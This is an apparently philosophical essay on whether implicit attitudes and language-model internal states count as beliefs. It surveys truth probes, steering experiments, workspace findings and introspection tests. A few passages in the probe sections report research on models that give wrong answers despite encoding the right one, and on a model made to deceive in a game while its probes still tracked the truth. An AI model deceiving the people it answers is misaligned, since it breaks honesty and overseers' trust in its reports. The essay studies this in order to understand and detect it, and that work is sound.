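Suppose psychologists changed Juliet's implicit attitude with a good argument, but her old responses came back after two days. Mandelbaum could say that she lost a belief and regained it, Levy that she has a patchy endorsement, and Schwitzgebel that she was closer to believing in equality for a while. They would agree about what happened to Juliet, and repeating the experiment with more people wouldn't make any of them change his description.

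It would help more to study beliefs that everyone accepts as beliefs. If people who change their minds about diet or politics also tend to drift back to their old views within days, then drifting back is no reason to deny that Juliet has a belief. Spaulding (2021), in *Beliefs and Biases*, notes that defenders of the belief view already argue this way, pointing out that many states we commonly call beliefs are unstable and resist evidence. She thinks both sides face a dilemma. A demanding standard for belief would exclude many ordinary beliefs along with implicit attitudes, and a lenient one might let in states that nobody wants to call beliefs.

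Some disagreements depend on facts about implicit attitudes that psychologists can discover, such as whether people detect long-standing attitudes directly or infer them, whether negation has an effect when people take it seriously, and whether changing an attitude changes behaviour. If implicit evaluations never distinguished "causes" from "prevents" in careful experiments, Mandelbaum would have to give up much of his argument or show that undisputed beliefs fail in the same way. Such findings would not settle whether Juliet's sincere denial outweighs her surprise, because someone who follows Hume will give more weight to what she feels convinced of, while someone who follows Bain will give more weight to what she is ready to do.

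### A comparison with stored grammar

Implicit attitudes and stored rules of grammar can both affect people without their intending it, but they do quite differently on the tests.

| Test | Stored rule of grammar | Implicit attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The speaker can't bring the rule to mind | People often predict their reactions to familiar groups, but may reject the content |
| Control | Deciding that the rule is wrong doesn't change it | New attitudes sometimes follow a change of mind; old ones change little or briefly |
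| Integration | Few beliefs can affect it, and it contributes mainly to speaking and understanding | Statements, arguments and reinterpretations can affect it; the effects on behaviour are weak |
| Rational standards | A linguist who denies the rule isn't inconsistent | A stereotype can conflict with what the person says; a mere liking can't |
| Content | Stating the rule may take concepts that the speaker lacks | The person has the concepts, but the state may be a stereotype, a liking or an image |

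Which rational standards apply depends on the state's content. If Juliet's surprise comes from a state that represents Black students as less able, she has good reason to be troubled by it, because it contradicts something she believes on good evidence. We can ask her to reconsider, and she can look for the assumption behind her surprise. The state may still not meet Malmgren's condition of direct revision by deliberation, since Juliet may only be able to change it slowly, by grading papers without names or spending more time with her Black students. If she merely feels less at ease with those students, she can regret the feeling and guard against its effects, but she has no contradiction to resolve.

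Stich's reasons for calling stored grammar subdoxastic therefore don't carry over to implicit attitudes as a group. The evidence for belief is strongest where a state concerns a definite claim and changes with the meaning of what the person learns, as people's response to Francis West did. It is much weaker for a long-standing unease that people can predict but no argument seems to change for more than a few days.

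## Testing a neural network's internal states for the roles of belief and inference

Psychologists have to infer Juliet's implicit attitude from how fast she presses two keys. Researchers studying a large language model, a neural network that writes by predicting one piece of text after another, can record every internal state, alter any of them and run the model on the same sentence again. They can test directly what a state does, but they still need a theory of belief to say whether that makes the state a belief.

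### Activations and probes

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and passes the lists through a series of layers. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, attention heads in each layer copy information from earlier tokens' lists into later ones, and another component processes each list by itself. The model uses the last token's list in the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They exist only while the model processes a text, so they are more like passing thoughts than standing beliefs. Any lasting information the model has, about Paris for example, is in its weights, the settings it keeps from training.

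A probe is a small separate model that receives the activations from one place in the network, but not the text, and tries to recover some piece of information. To train a truth probe, researchers run many sentences that they know to be true or false through the language model, record the activations, and adjust the probe until its answers match the labels. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

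probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total)

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes an imaginary model with only two activations. Suppose the probe's weights are 1.5 and −0.5, its constant is −0.3, and "Paris is the capital of France" produces the activations 2 and 1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.2, so the probe gives the sentence a probability of 0.9. The two weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability. Researchers call a direction a truth direction if it separates true sentences from false ones.

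### The four conditions

Decision theorists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices. A person who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. They therefore propose looking inside the model, and set four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

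| Condition | What it requires | What it rules out | Test it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded values are mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned | States that carry little information about truth | Functional (input) and content |
| Coherence | The values roughly obey logic and probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change them | States that respond to phrasing instead of meaning | Functional (internal) and normative |
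| Uniformity | One decoding method works for all subjects | Separate signals for, say, cities and numbers | Content |
| Use | The model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Information that is present but idle | Functional (output) |

The approach is broadly functionalist. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the general procedure as taking a candidate state and checking whether it performs the functions that common sense assigns to beliefs.

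Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, since a model that had read only false claims about geography might reasonably believe them. They chose accuracy because it is easier to check and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. They compared this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we would begin with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. Accuracy is therefore a good place to start, but an inaccurate state could still be a belief, just as a person whose friends have all lied to her can have many false beliefs.

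A probe can be perfectly accurate on a badly chosen set of sentences. Suppose that ours gives these values, and that we count anything above 0.5 as "true":

| Sentence | Probe's value |
|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 0.9 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | 0.7 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | 0.2 |
| Lyon is not the capital of France | 0.1 |

If we test the probe only on the sentences without "not", it gets everything right, but it gets every negated sentence wrong. A sentence and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1, but the Paris pair adds up to 1.6 and the Lyon pair to 0.3. We could force each pair to add up to 1 by dividing both values by their sum, but that coherence would come from our calculation and would be no evidence about the network's internal state. It would also lower "Paris is the capital of France" to 0.56 and raise "Lyon is the capital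 of France" to 0.67, so the probe would be wrong about Lyon even without a negation.

Early truth probes generalized poorly to negated sentences. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

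A state that recorded how closely two ideas are connected would explain such a failure. *how well do truth probes generalise*, a post on LessWrong, discusses "close association" as something a model might represent instead of truth, with Beijing and China as the example. A probe that read association would rate both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" highly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports almost exactly this pattern in the early layers of a network. From layer 4 on, probes trained on simple facts separated true from false nearly perfectly, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked false negated sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negations well. The model seems to link the ideas in early layers and process "not" in later ones, so a probe's success can depend on which layer it reads.

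Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether by training a probe for coherence. If the probe gives *p* to a sentence and *q* to its negation, their method penalises it by

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)².

The first term is zero when the two values add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from setting both to 0.5. Our Paris pair would receive a penalty of 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85, whereas values of 0.9 and 0.1 would receive only 0.01. But the formula contains no term for truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein object that a probe could also get a low penalty by tracking many other properties, such as whether most Westerners believe the sentence.

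Coherence is also limited evidence that a network passes the normative test, because, as Malmgren pointed out, states can be consistent by chance. High coherence would be good evidence that the network's states respond to meaning, but it wouldn't show that the network is irrational when those states conflict.

Uniformity is the hardest condition to justify as part of what belief is. Nobody knows whether the human brain marks claims about cities and claims about numbers in the same way, and people would still have beliefs if it didn't. Herrmann and Levinstein call the condition pragmatic, because a uniform state would let us find out what a model believes on subjects where we don't know the answer. They allow that a model without such a state might still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single belief-like representation.

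### Applying the conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, a study for the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They studied models that generate text from left to right, using linear probes on the residual stream (the list of numbers that a token carries from layer to layer) and on the output of single attention heads. They used controlled probes. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. A typical control is to train a similar probe on arbitrary labels and see whether it does just as well.

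On accuracy, Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models showed strong sensitivity to truth. On use, changing the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did afterwards. Coherence was only moderate. They measured it by calibrating the probes, so that their values could serve as probabilities, and by testing them across datasets. On uniformity, probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, with especially encouraging results for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, if the right theory is one like minimal functionalism, which requires comparatively little of a belief's role.

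That conclusion is reasonable as long as we keep its condition. The study supports the view that some states respond to truth and affect behaviour. It gives less support to the claim that they combine with one another as widely as ordinary beliefs do, because coherence was its weakest result.

A moderate coherence score doesn't disqualify a state from being a belief, because people's degrees of belief aren't perfectly coherent either. For a rough comparison, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far models' probabilities for a claim and its negation were from adding up to 1. Qwen3.8-27B missed by 0.293 when the probabilities were taken from its first token, and by 0.122 when it put them into words. Jev, a specialised decision model, missed by 0.064. These figures come from outputs, not activations, and they depend on how the models are asked. It would be more useful to know whether a state's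 errors are scattered or follow a pattern, as they do if the state doesn't respond to the word "not".

Other studies seem to contradict the finding on uniformity. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of several tasks in three small models and found that the probes generally failed on other tasks. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on a set of common misconceptions and tested them on a set with passages, questions and answers. The probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe trained on the second set scored 0.99, so the information was there, but in a direction almost at right angles to the old one.

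Training a probe on several datasets often helps it transfer to new subjects. In *The Confidence Manifold*, it improved transfer to science and common-sense questions by 31 and 28 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, but by at most 5.2 points in models from the much older GPT-2 family. This fits Mendozza and Søgaard's result, but it doesn't follow that the models have one truth direction. For example, a network could have one activation that is 1 for true sentences about cities, −1 for false ones and 0 for sentences about sums, and a second that is 1 for true sentences about sums, −1 for false ones and 0 for sentences about cities. A probe trained only on cities would learn nothing about sums, but one trained on both could classify every sentence correctly by adding the two activations, even though the network keeps two separate signals. To tell whether the network has one shared signal or several,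 we need to test the probe on a third subject that it wasn't trained on.

Uniformity also seems to depend on how a company trains its model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that the similarity between two probes' directions, weighted by how the test data varied, almost perfectly predicted how well a probe would transfer between domains. The directions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were closer to those for other kinds of truth before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, than after it. If post-training can move them apart, a good result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Most of these studies also use open models of modest size, since outsiders can't read the activations of the leading commercial ones.

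### Information that a model doesn't use

A network's activations can carry information that never affects its output, just as the temperature of a car's paintwork carries information about the weather that nothing in the car uses. A probe is trained to match labels using any pattern in the activations that helps, so it may rely on one that later layers don't use. As *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues, reading a variable off a network's activations doesn't show that it governs the network's choices, and an experiment that also changes the activations is a stronger test.

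In our toy model, subtracting 1.76 times the probe's weights from the activations changes them from 2 and 1 to −0.64 and 1.88. The probe's total falls from 2.2 to −2.2, and its value for "Paris is the capital of France" drops from 0.9 to 0.1. This drop was guaranteed, because we chose the change to produce it. We then run the rest of the network on the altered activations and see whether its output changes. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a 2023 experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true. They compared the probabilities it gave to the words "True" and "False" with and without such changes.

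If the answer switches from "True" to "False", the direction affects how the model labels sentences, but an ordinary belief has other uses too. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a better test. Someone tells the model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. We alter the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" in the direction of falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the state has contributed to practical advice, even though no one asked whether the sentence was true. The more such tasks the state affects in a sensible way, the closer it comes to the role of belief. Evans's rat did not meet this standard because its state only led it to avoid one food.

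Some of the information in a model's activations does seem to have no effect on its behaviour. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) could read from a model's activations how expert its audience was, but steering along that direction didn't change the model's behaviour, while steering along other probe directions did. The study concludes that the model encodes the audience's expertise without acting on it while it writes. This may be too strong, because the model might use the same information in a different layer, or in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a similar gap between decoding and steering with medical questions in two small open models. That result concerns only one fixed way of steering, so another intervention might have corrected the errors.

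A successful intervention can also mislead. It may push the activations to values that no sentence would produce. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) cites evidence that steering can work through dormant pathways, connections that the network wouldn't normally use for the task. In that case, the intervention gives the state a causal role it doesn't normally have. Swapping in activations that the same network produced for a different sentence reduces this risk, because those activations occur naturally, though perhaps not together with the activations left unchanged.

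The same study shows that failing to decode something doesn't prove its absence. The researchers added function vectors, which are patterns of activation that make a model carry out a particular task, and could steer the model with more than 90 percent accuracy. But when they applied the model's final step to the vectors to see which words the vectors favoured, the words made no sense. The researchers suggest that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than its answer. Such a vector could fully satisfy the condition of use without being a belief, just as the instruction to put age before colour isn't a belief.

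*Not One Belief* mentions that Orgad and colleagues found cases in which a model encodes the right answer but gives a wrong one. The model may not have used the information, or it may have used it to produce the wrong answer, as liars use their beliefs to say false things. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a deceptive model would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one. To test which explanation is right, we could alter the state that encodes the right answer. If the model's wrong answer changes, the state was helping to produce it; otherwise, the state probably wasn't being used.

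The functional test requires one state to play the whole role of belief, but there is some evidence that language models split this role between different states. *Not One Belief* describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models first answered a question and stated their confidence, then decided whether to give a user the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while their token probabilities tracked whether it was right. In Gemma models, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often they abstained. Token probabilities therefore seem to be better connected to the world and stated confidence to action, whereas a belief should be connected to both. Calling each signal a partial belief would be like calling a thermometer and a heating switch a thermostat when the thermometer doesn't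 control the switch.

### Truth, likely text or common opinion

Even a state that meets all four conditions may represent something other than truth. The simplest alternative is that it represents the wording of the sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the words in the sentences Marks and Tegmark used, and on most of those sets the classifiers did little better than guessing. The probes must therefore detect more than the words.

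A comparison in *How High Is 0.6?* suggests what a probe might sometimes detect instead of truth. Probes trained on sentences of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" were tested on sentences of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*". In the 13-billion-parameter version of the model Llama 2, the probe got 7 percent right, which is far worse than guessing, so it must have picked up something systematic. The state it detected may represent that the first number is larger. If so, the probe would get every "larger than" sentence right and every "smaller than" sentence wrong, which is almost what happened. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the probe got 55 percent right, which fits neither this explanation nor truth very well.

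A model that learns by predicting text might also represent which sentences people are likely to write. To separate likelihood from truth, researchers use sentences that are true but unlikely, such as "Beijing is not in France". Success with negations in the middle layers therefore counts against the idea that the states there track only likelihood. Some sceptics argue more generally that a system trained only to predict the next token can't represent anything else. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people track the truth about many things.

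*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides experimental support for this reply. The researchers gave ordinary language models long sequences from 40 artificial processes, each of which moves between hidden states and emits symbols. Statisticians call the probabilities of the hidden states, given the symbols so far, a "belief state". Two belief states can imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. Probes of the models' activations recovered more about the belief states than next-symbol probabilities would contain, except where, in theory, there was nothing more to recover. The activations therefore represented more than the next token, though the models still anticipated only symbols, and these belief states aren't beliefs in the philosophers' sense.

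A truth probe may also be detecting what the model is about to say. If researchers train it only on honest answers, the true answer always matches the one the model is about to give, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used a game in which a model sometimes had to deceive. When the model was deceiving, probes trained on its cooperative answers still identified the true answer in the middle layers but gave the opposite answer in later layers. The later states would then be closer to a plan for what to say than to a belief. To avoid this problem, the paper recommends training probes on deceptive answers too, and varying which symbol stands for which answer.

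A truth probe might also be tracking common opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined false statements that people in a past era believed. A probe that separated these from other false statements used a direction nearly at right angles to the truth probe's, so truth and that era's opinion were different signals in the models studied. According to the paper, truth probes may still track coherence or likelihood. The result also can't rule out that they track present-day expert opinion, which agrees with the labels on almost any dataset we could build because experts supply the labels.

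One way round this is to use facts that hold only in a story in the prompt, about which the experts have no opinion. In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, Steele and colleagues (2026) studied how three models separate what is true in a story from what a character believes. They found that the network stores both kinds of value, such as a colour, in the same form, in what they call a slot. A separate router selects the value needed to answer a question. When they transplanted the stored form from one kind of case to the other, the model's answer moved 87 to 95 percent of the way to the transplanted value. So a probe that detects "blue" in the slot doesn't show whether the model treats blue as the real colour or as the colour a character believes something to be.

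Representationalists about belief already accept that finding a representation isn't enough to show that it is a belief. For a network, we would also have to find out how other parts use the stored value. On the best-supported reading of the truth probes, the middle layers of some larger models contain states that track the truth of simple, settled claims across changes of wording. It is much less certain whether those states represent truth or what reliable texts say, and tests on textbook facts alone can't decide it.

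### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It could have memorised this completion or first worked out that the state is Texas.

The researchers approximated the network with a more readable one made of features, which are patterns of activation that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced which features contributed to the answer. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The network also had a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both explanations could be true.

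To test the tracing, the researchers intervened on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features recorded from a different sentence, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a probe could have given, because it shows that the intermediate state affects the answer and that its effect depends on which U.S. state it represents. If the Texas features had only indicated that the model was about to say "Austin", we would have no reason to expect this swap to produce California's capital.

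However, the experiment doesn't show that the model began from a belief. The features represent Texas, and Texas isn't true or false. A premise would have to be something like "Dallas is in Texas". The Texas features might express this premise by becoming active in response to "Dallas", in the way that writing "Texas" beside "Dallas" on a form can state where Dallas is. They might also become active only because the model associates the two words, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

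Whether the model's process counts as inference therefore depends on the account. Laukaityte and Colombo already allow that artificial systems may infer, and the step through Texas seems to fit their definition if the information matters to the system in the way they require. Kiefer could accept it too, because the steps connect representational states and tend to lead from truths to truths. Boghossian excludes computers, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model took Dallas's location to support its answer. Wright requires the thinker's own reasons and Smithies requires consciously accessible premises, so both would first ask who or what the thinker is. Ludwig and Munroe could say that the process has the form of reasoning but is not reasoning.

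Further experiments could most easily settle whether the transition depends on logical form, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. The swap shows that the last step works for more than one state, but the network might have learned a separate link from each state to its capital. We could tell the model in the prompt that the town of Varn is in the province of Ostel and that the capital of Ostel is Mirith, then ask for the capital of the province containing Varn. It can't have learned these links in training. If it answered "Mirith", and replacing its internal state for Ostel with one for another invented province changed the answer accordingly, the transition would look much more like a bare inference. We should also tell it that Mirith is *not* the capital of Ostel and see whether it stops giving that answer.

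Researchers could combine this with a truth probe. They could tell the model that Varn lies in Ostel, then alter the activations so that the probe classifies this sentence as false, while leaving the representations of Varn and Ostel unchanged. If the model no longer answered "Mirith" but could still repeat what it was told, then the state that marks the sentence as true would be playing part of the role of a premise.

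## Who or what would hold a network's beliefs, and which standards apply?

If the experiment with Varn and Ostel succeeded, some state inside the model would partly function as a premise, but we would still have to say whose premise it was. Stich didn't face this question, because if the record of disparity is anyone's belief, it is the viewer's. With a language model, there are several candidates. One is the network, meaning the weights that a company trains once and then runs in many conversations at the same time. Another is an instance, meaning the network together with the text of one conversation. A third is the character that the network presents in that conversation, usually a helpful assistant. We might also say that the belief belongs to no one.

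The candidates can differ in what they believe. Suppose a user asks a model to play a medieval astronomer, and it states that the Sun goes round the Earth. After the game, it states the opposite. If the network believes both statements, its beliefs contradict each other, although nothing seems to have gone wrong. We can avoid this by crediting one belief to the astronomer and the other to the assistant. But a novelist can also write two characters who disagree without creating two believers. Anyone who credits beliefs to the assistant has to explain why it is more than a character in a story. They could point out that companies train the network to return to this character by default, and that the assistant gives advice and carries out tasks for real people.

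Whether a sentence describes a whole or a part depends on which candidate is the believer. If the network is the believer, "The network believes that Dallas is in Texas" describes a whole, and a sentence about the network's truth direction describes a part. If the assistant is the believer, the entire network is more like the assistant's brain, so both sentences describe mechanism. If the believer is an instance, which includes the text of its conversation, something the user mentioned earlier may count as information the instance has stored, even though it isn't in the weights. If no one holds the belief, the activation can still have content, as the record of disparity does.

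### Low-level states in a language model

The limits that matter for belief are those on access, control and integration, even though an engineer might call every activation low-level because it is a number. We can partly test for these limits before we settle who or what would hold the beliefs, by checking which of its states a network can put into words and use for many different tasks.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked this about Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They borrowed an idea from global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes access conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. To find states that the model could verbalise, they measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer's activations, for the same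 token and later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

J and the model's last step, which turns the final activations into probabilities, together give a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, in an average context, to say "spider" now or later. The J-space is the set of states that can be made by combining a few of these directions. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at a time, and they account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the activations.

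The researchers chose these directions for their link with words, so it isn't surprising that changing them changes what the model says. The model also relies on them in reasoning it doesn't write out, which is more surprising. When it completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-space contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps in Sonnet 4.5 produced the answer that fit the new word 70 percent of the time.

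To test whether the J-space was special, the researchers also built representations of the unspoken concepts without using J. The part of each representation inside the J-space usually explained only 10 to 15 percent of its variance, but swapping that part changed the answer as predicted on 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest had the predicted effect on 28 percent of trials, and on only 6 percent when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

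One of their experiments closely resembles Stich's comparison between a stored rule and a belief in the same rule. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So whatever guides its writing seems to carry the same information as the J-space state but has far fewer uses.

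Claude's information about line length is an even better candidate for a low-level state. Claude can continue a text and break its lines at about the right place, so it must have this information. While it was doing this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and Claude answered "46", or "65" after a swap. The question may produce a new, reportable state from one that remains isolated, as Stich thought a question about the pupils would.

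### Integration and control

In a test of integration, the researchers swapped one concept for another in several questions. After they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps produced the matching answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for number words. The method may partly explain the failures, because it covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens and may miss how the model represents small numbers.

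In a response that Anthropic invited for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that the model has a set of accessible representations, but they aren't convinced that these form a unified stream. Some might be accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little influence on one another. The method also selects directions with large effects, which could explain why they influence so much of the network. If this is right, the network's representations would be accessible without being integrated, although access and integration usually go together in people.

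There is some evidence of unity. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space in successively later layers, so earlier contents seem to lead to later ones. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but takes no firm position on whether it is a global workspace.

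Claude also has some control over what enters the J-space. When the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared there. When they told it to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they told it to think about the concept, but more often than when they gave no instruction. This is managerial control at most. To test evaluative control, we would have to give the model evidence against something it represents as true and see whether the representation changes. Like the Texas features, a word such as "spider" in the J-space doesn't show which proposition, if any, the model takes to be true.

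### Can a model report its own activations?

Gurnee and colleagues also told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. In one version, they started the model's answer with a claim that it had found such a thought. Although they had planted nothing, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", and the elephant direction had been active while it read the question. When they added the lightning direction during the user's turn, the model reported lightning. In most trials it named the planted concept without saying the word earlier in its answer. When they added only the part of a concept's representation outside the J-space, the model seldom named the concept, even when the added activity was several times stronger.

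This is good evidence that an earlier activation can shape a model's later reports about itself, but weaker evidence that the model can identify the activation's source. In the elephant case, the model picked out something that was active, but nobody had planted it. The researchers supplied the claim that someone had. Dehaene and Naccache also cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it did a sum had little to do with how it actually reached the answer. A model may therefore be able to report a result but not the process that led to it, much as Julesz's viewers could report depth but not how they saw it.

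Stich's test of access uses questions about the world, so it doesn't require speakers to report their own states. The experiment on identifying the language of a passage comes closer to that test, and it would still count if the planted-thought results had another explanation.

*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, suggests that Anthropic's earlier results on "introspection" may have another explanation once researchers add proper controls. It also objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. The claims about reasoning and report do seem falsifiable, since swapping the rest of a representation could have worked as well as swapping its J-space part, which would have counted against them. The objection is stronger against treating the J-space as a measure of experience.

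### Why the workspace doesn't settle the question of experience

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on phenomenal consciousness. When they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token in some of the middle layers, the model described its own stream of consciousness in a flat, mechanical way. It also gave a flat, mechanical description when asked to imagine how someone feels on opening a letter from a person they haven't heard from in years. The J-space seems to help produce the language of experience whether the model is describing itself or someone else, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was describing experiences of its own.

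Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of consciousness, hold that being conscious of something just is having it in the workspace. They think Claude has many of the ingredients but differs from people in important ways. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and it processes each token in a single pass through the layers, whereas loops of activity sustain the contents of the brain's workspace.

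Butlin and colleagues think the results should make us modestly more confident that language models are phenomenally conscious, but they remain highly uncertain. Scientists developed workspace theory mainly by comparing conscious and unconscious states in humans. These comparisons can't reveal a condition that both kinds of state meet, such as occurring in living cells. If experience depends on such a condition, a network could have a complete workspace and still lack experience.

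### From internal states to behaviour

David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or being fairly confident that something is so. A major challenge for this programme is what he calls thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's relevant attitudes. A list of J-space words falls short of such a log. It can show that "spider" is active, but the log should also record whether the system believes that the animal is a spider, doubts it, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

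In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein take beliefs and desires to require internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They consider theories of representation based on information, causes, structure and biological function, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. Part of the evidence is that a model given only lists of moves from the board game Othello developed internal states from which researchers could read off the position on the board.

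Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident that models have stable dispositions to act. If a model wants to win a game and believes that a certain move will win it, it should choose that move however we word the question. They found some encouraging evidence from games but considered the data inconclusive. Without stable dispositions, a model might represent the world accurately and still have no beliefs, because nothing would connect its representations with its actions.

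In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods can't provide this connection by themselves. What researchers find also depends heavily on the concepts they look for. In the Othello research, the results differed greatly when researchers labelled pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Acceptance, the state of the commander who assumed that the enemy had taken the hill, is a further problem. Someone who accepts a claim relies on it in deciding what to do, whether or not she believes it. A state of acceptance could therefore meet much the same conditions as a belief, and a truth probe wouldn't distinguish the two.

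Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the circumstances. Belief should follow the evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change. A commander who merely accepts, as a precaution, that the enemy has taken a hill might stop assuming it if he learned that being wrong would do no harm, even though he had learned nothing about where the enemy was. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin with a network's behaviour across many settings and then study its internals to explain that behaviour.

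This is a good reason to vary the stakes, but not clearly a reason to give behaviour priority. Researchers could make the consequences of a mistake worse and record whether a candidate state, the model's answer or both changed. Behaviour alone wouldn't show whether one state guided all the answers or several states happened to produce consistent ones.

### Predicting decisions from a degree of belief

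In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) started from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average.

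Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Some decisions were bets that paid *r* points if the event happened and lost one point otherwise. Someone who only wants to maximise expected points should take the bet when the event's probability is above 1 ÷ (*r* + 1), which is 20 percent if *r* is 4. Other prompts presented equivalent choices by stating a probability threshold or the penalties for different mistakes.

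Smolin and Wilder supposed that one hidden number, *z*, stood for the model's degree of belief about each case. They assumed that

log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*,

where β is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. As an illustration, suppose the threshold is 20 percent and β is 3. A model with a *z* of 0.3 should then say yes about 83 percent of the time, and one with a *z* of 0.1 about 8 percent of the time. The researchers estimated α and β for each prompt from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and predicted the others.

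For the most capable models, the predictions generally ranked 80 to 95 percent of comparisons correctly, where guessing would get half right. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive power that came from using all the other answers. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably help. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording, and they often needed a higher probability to place a bet than to make an equivalent decision. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

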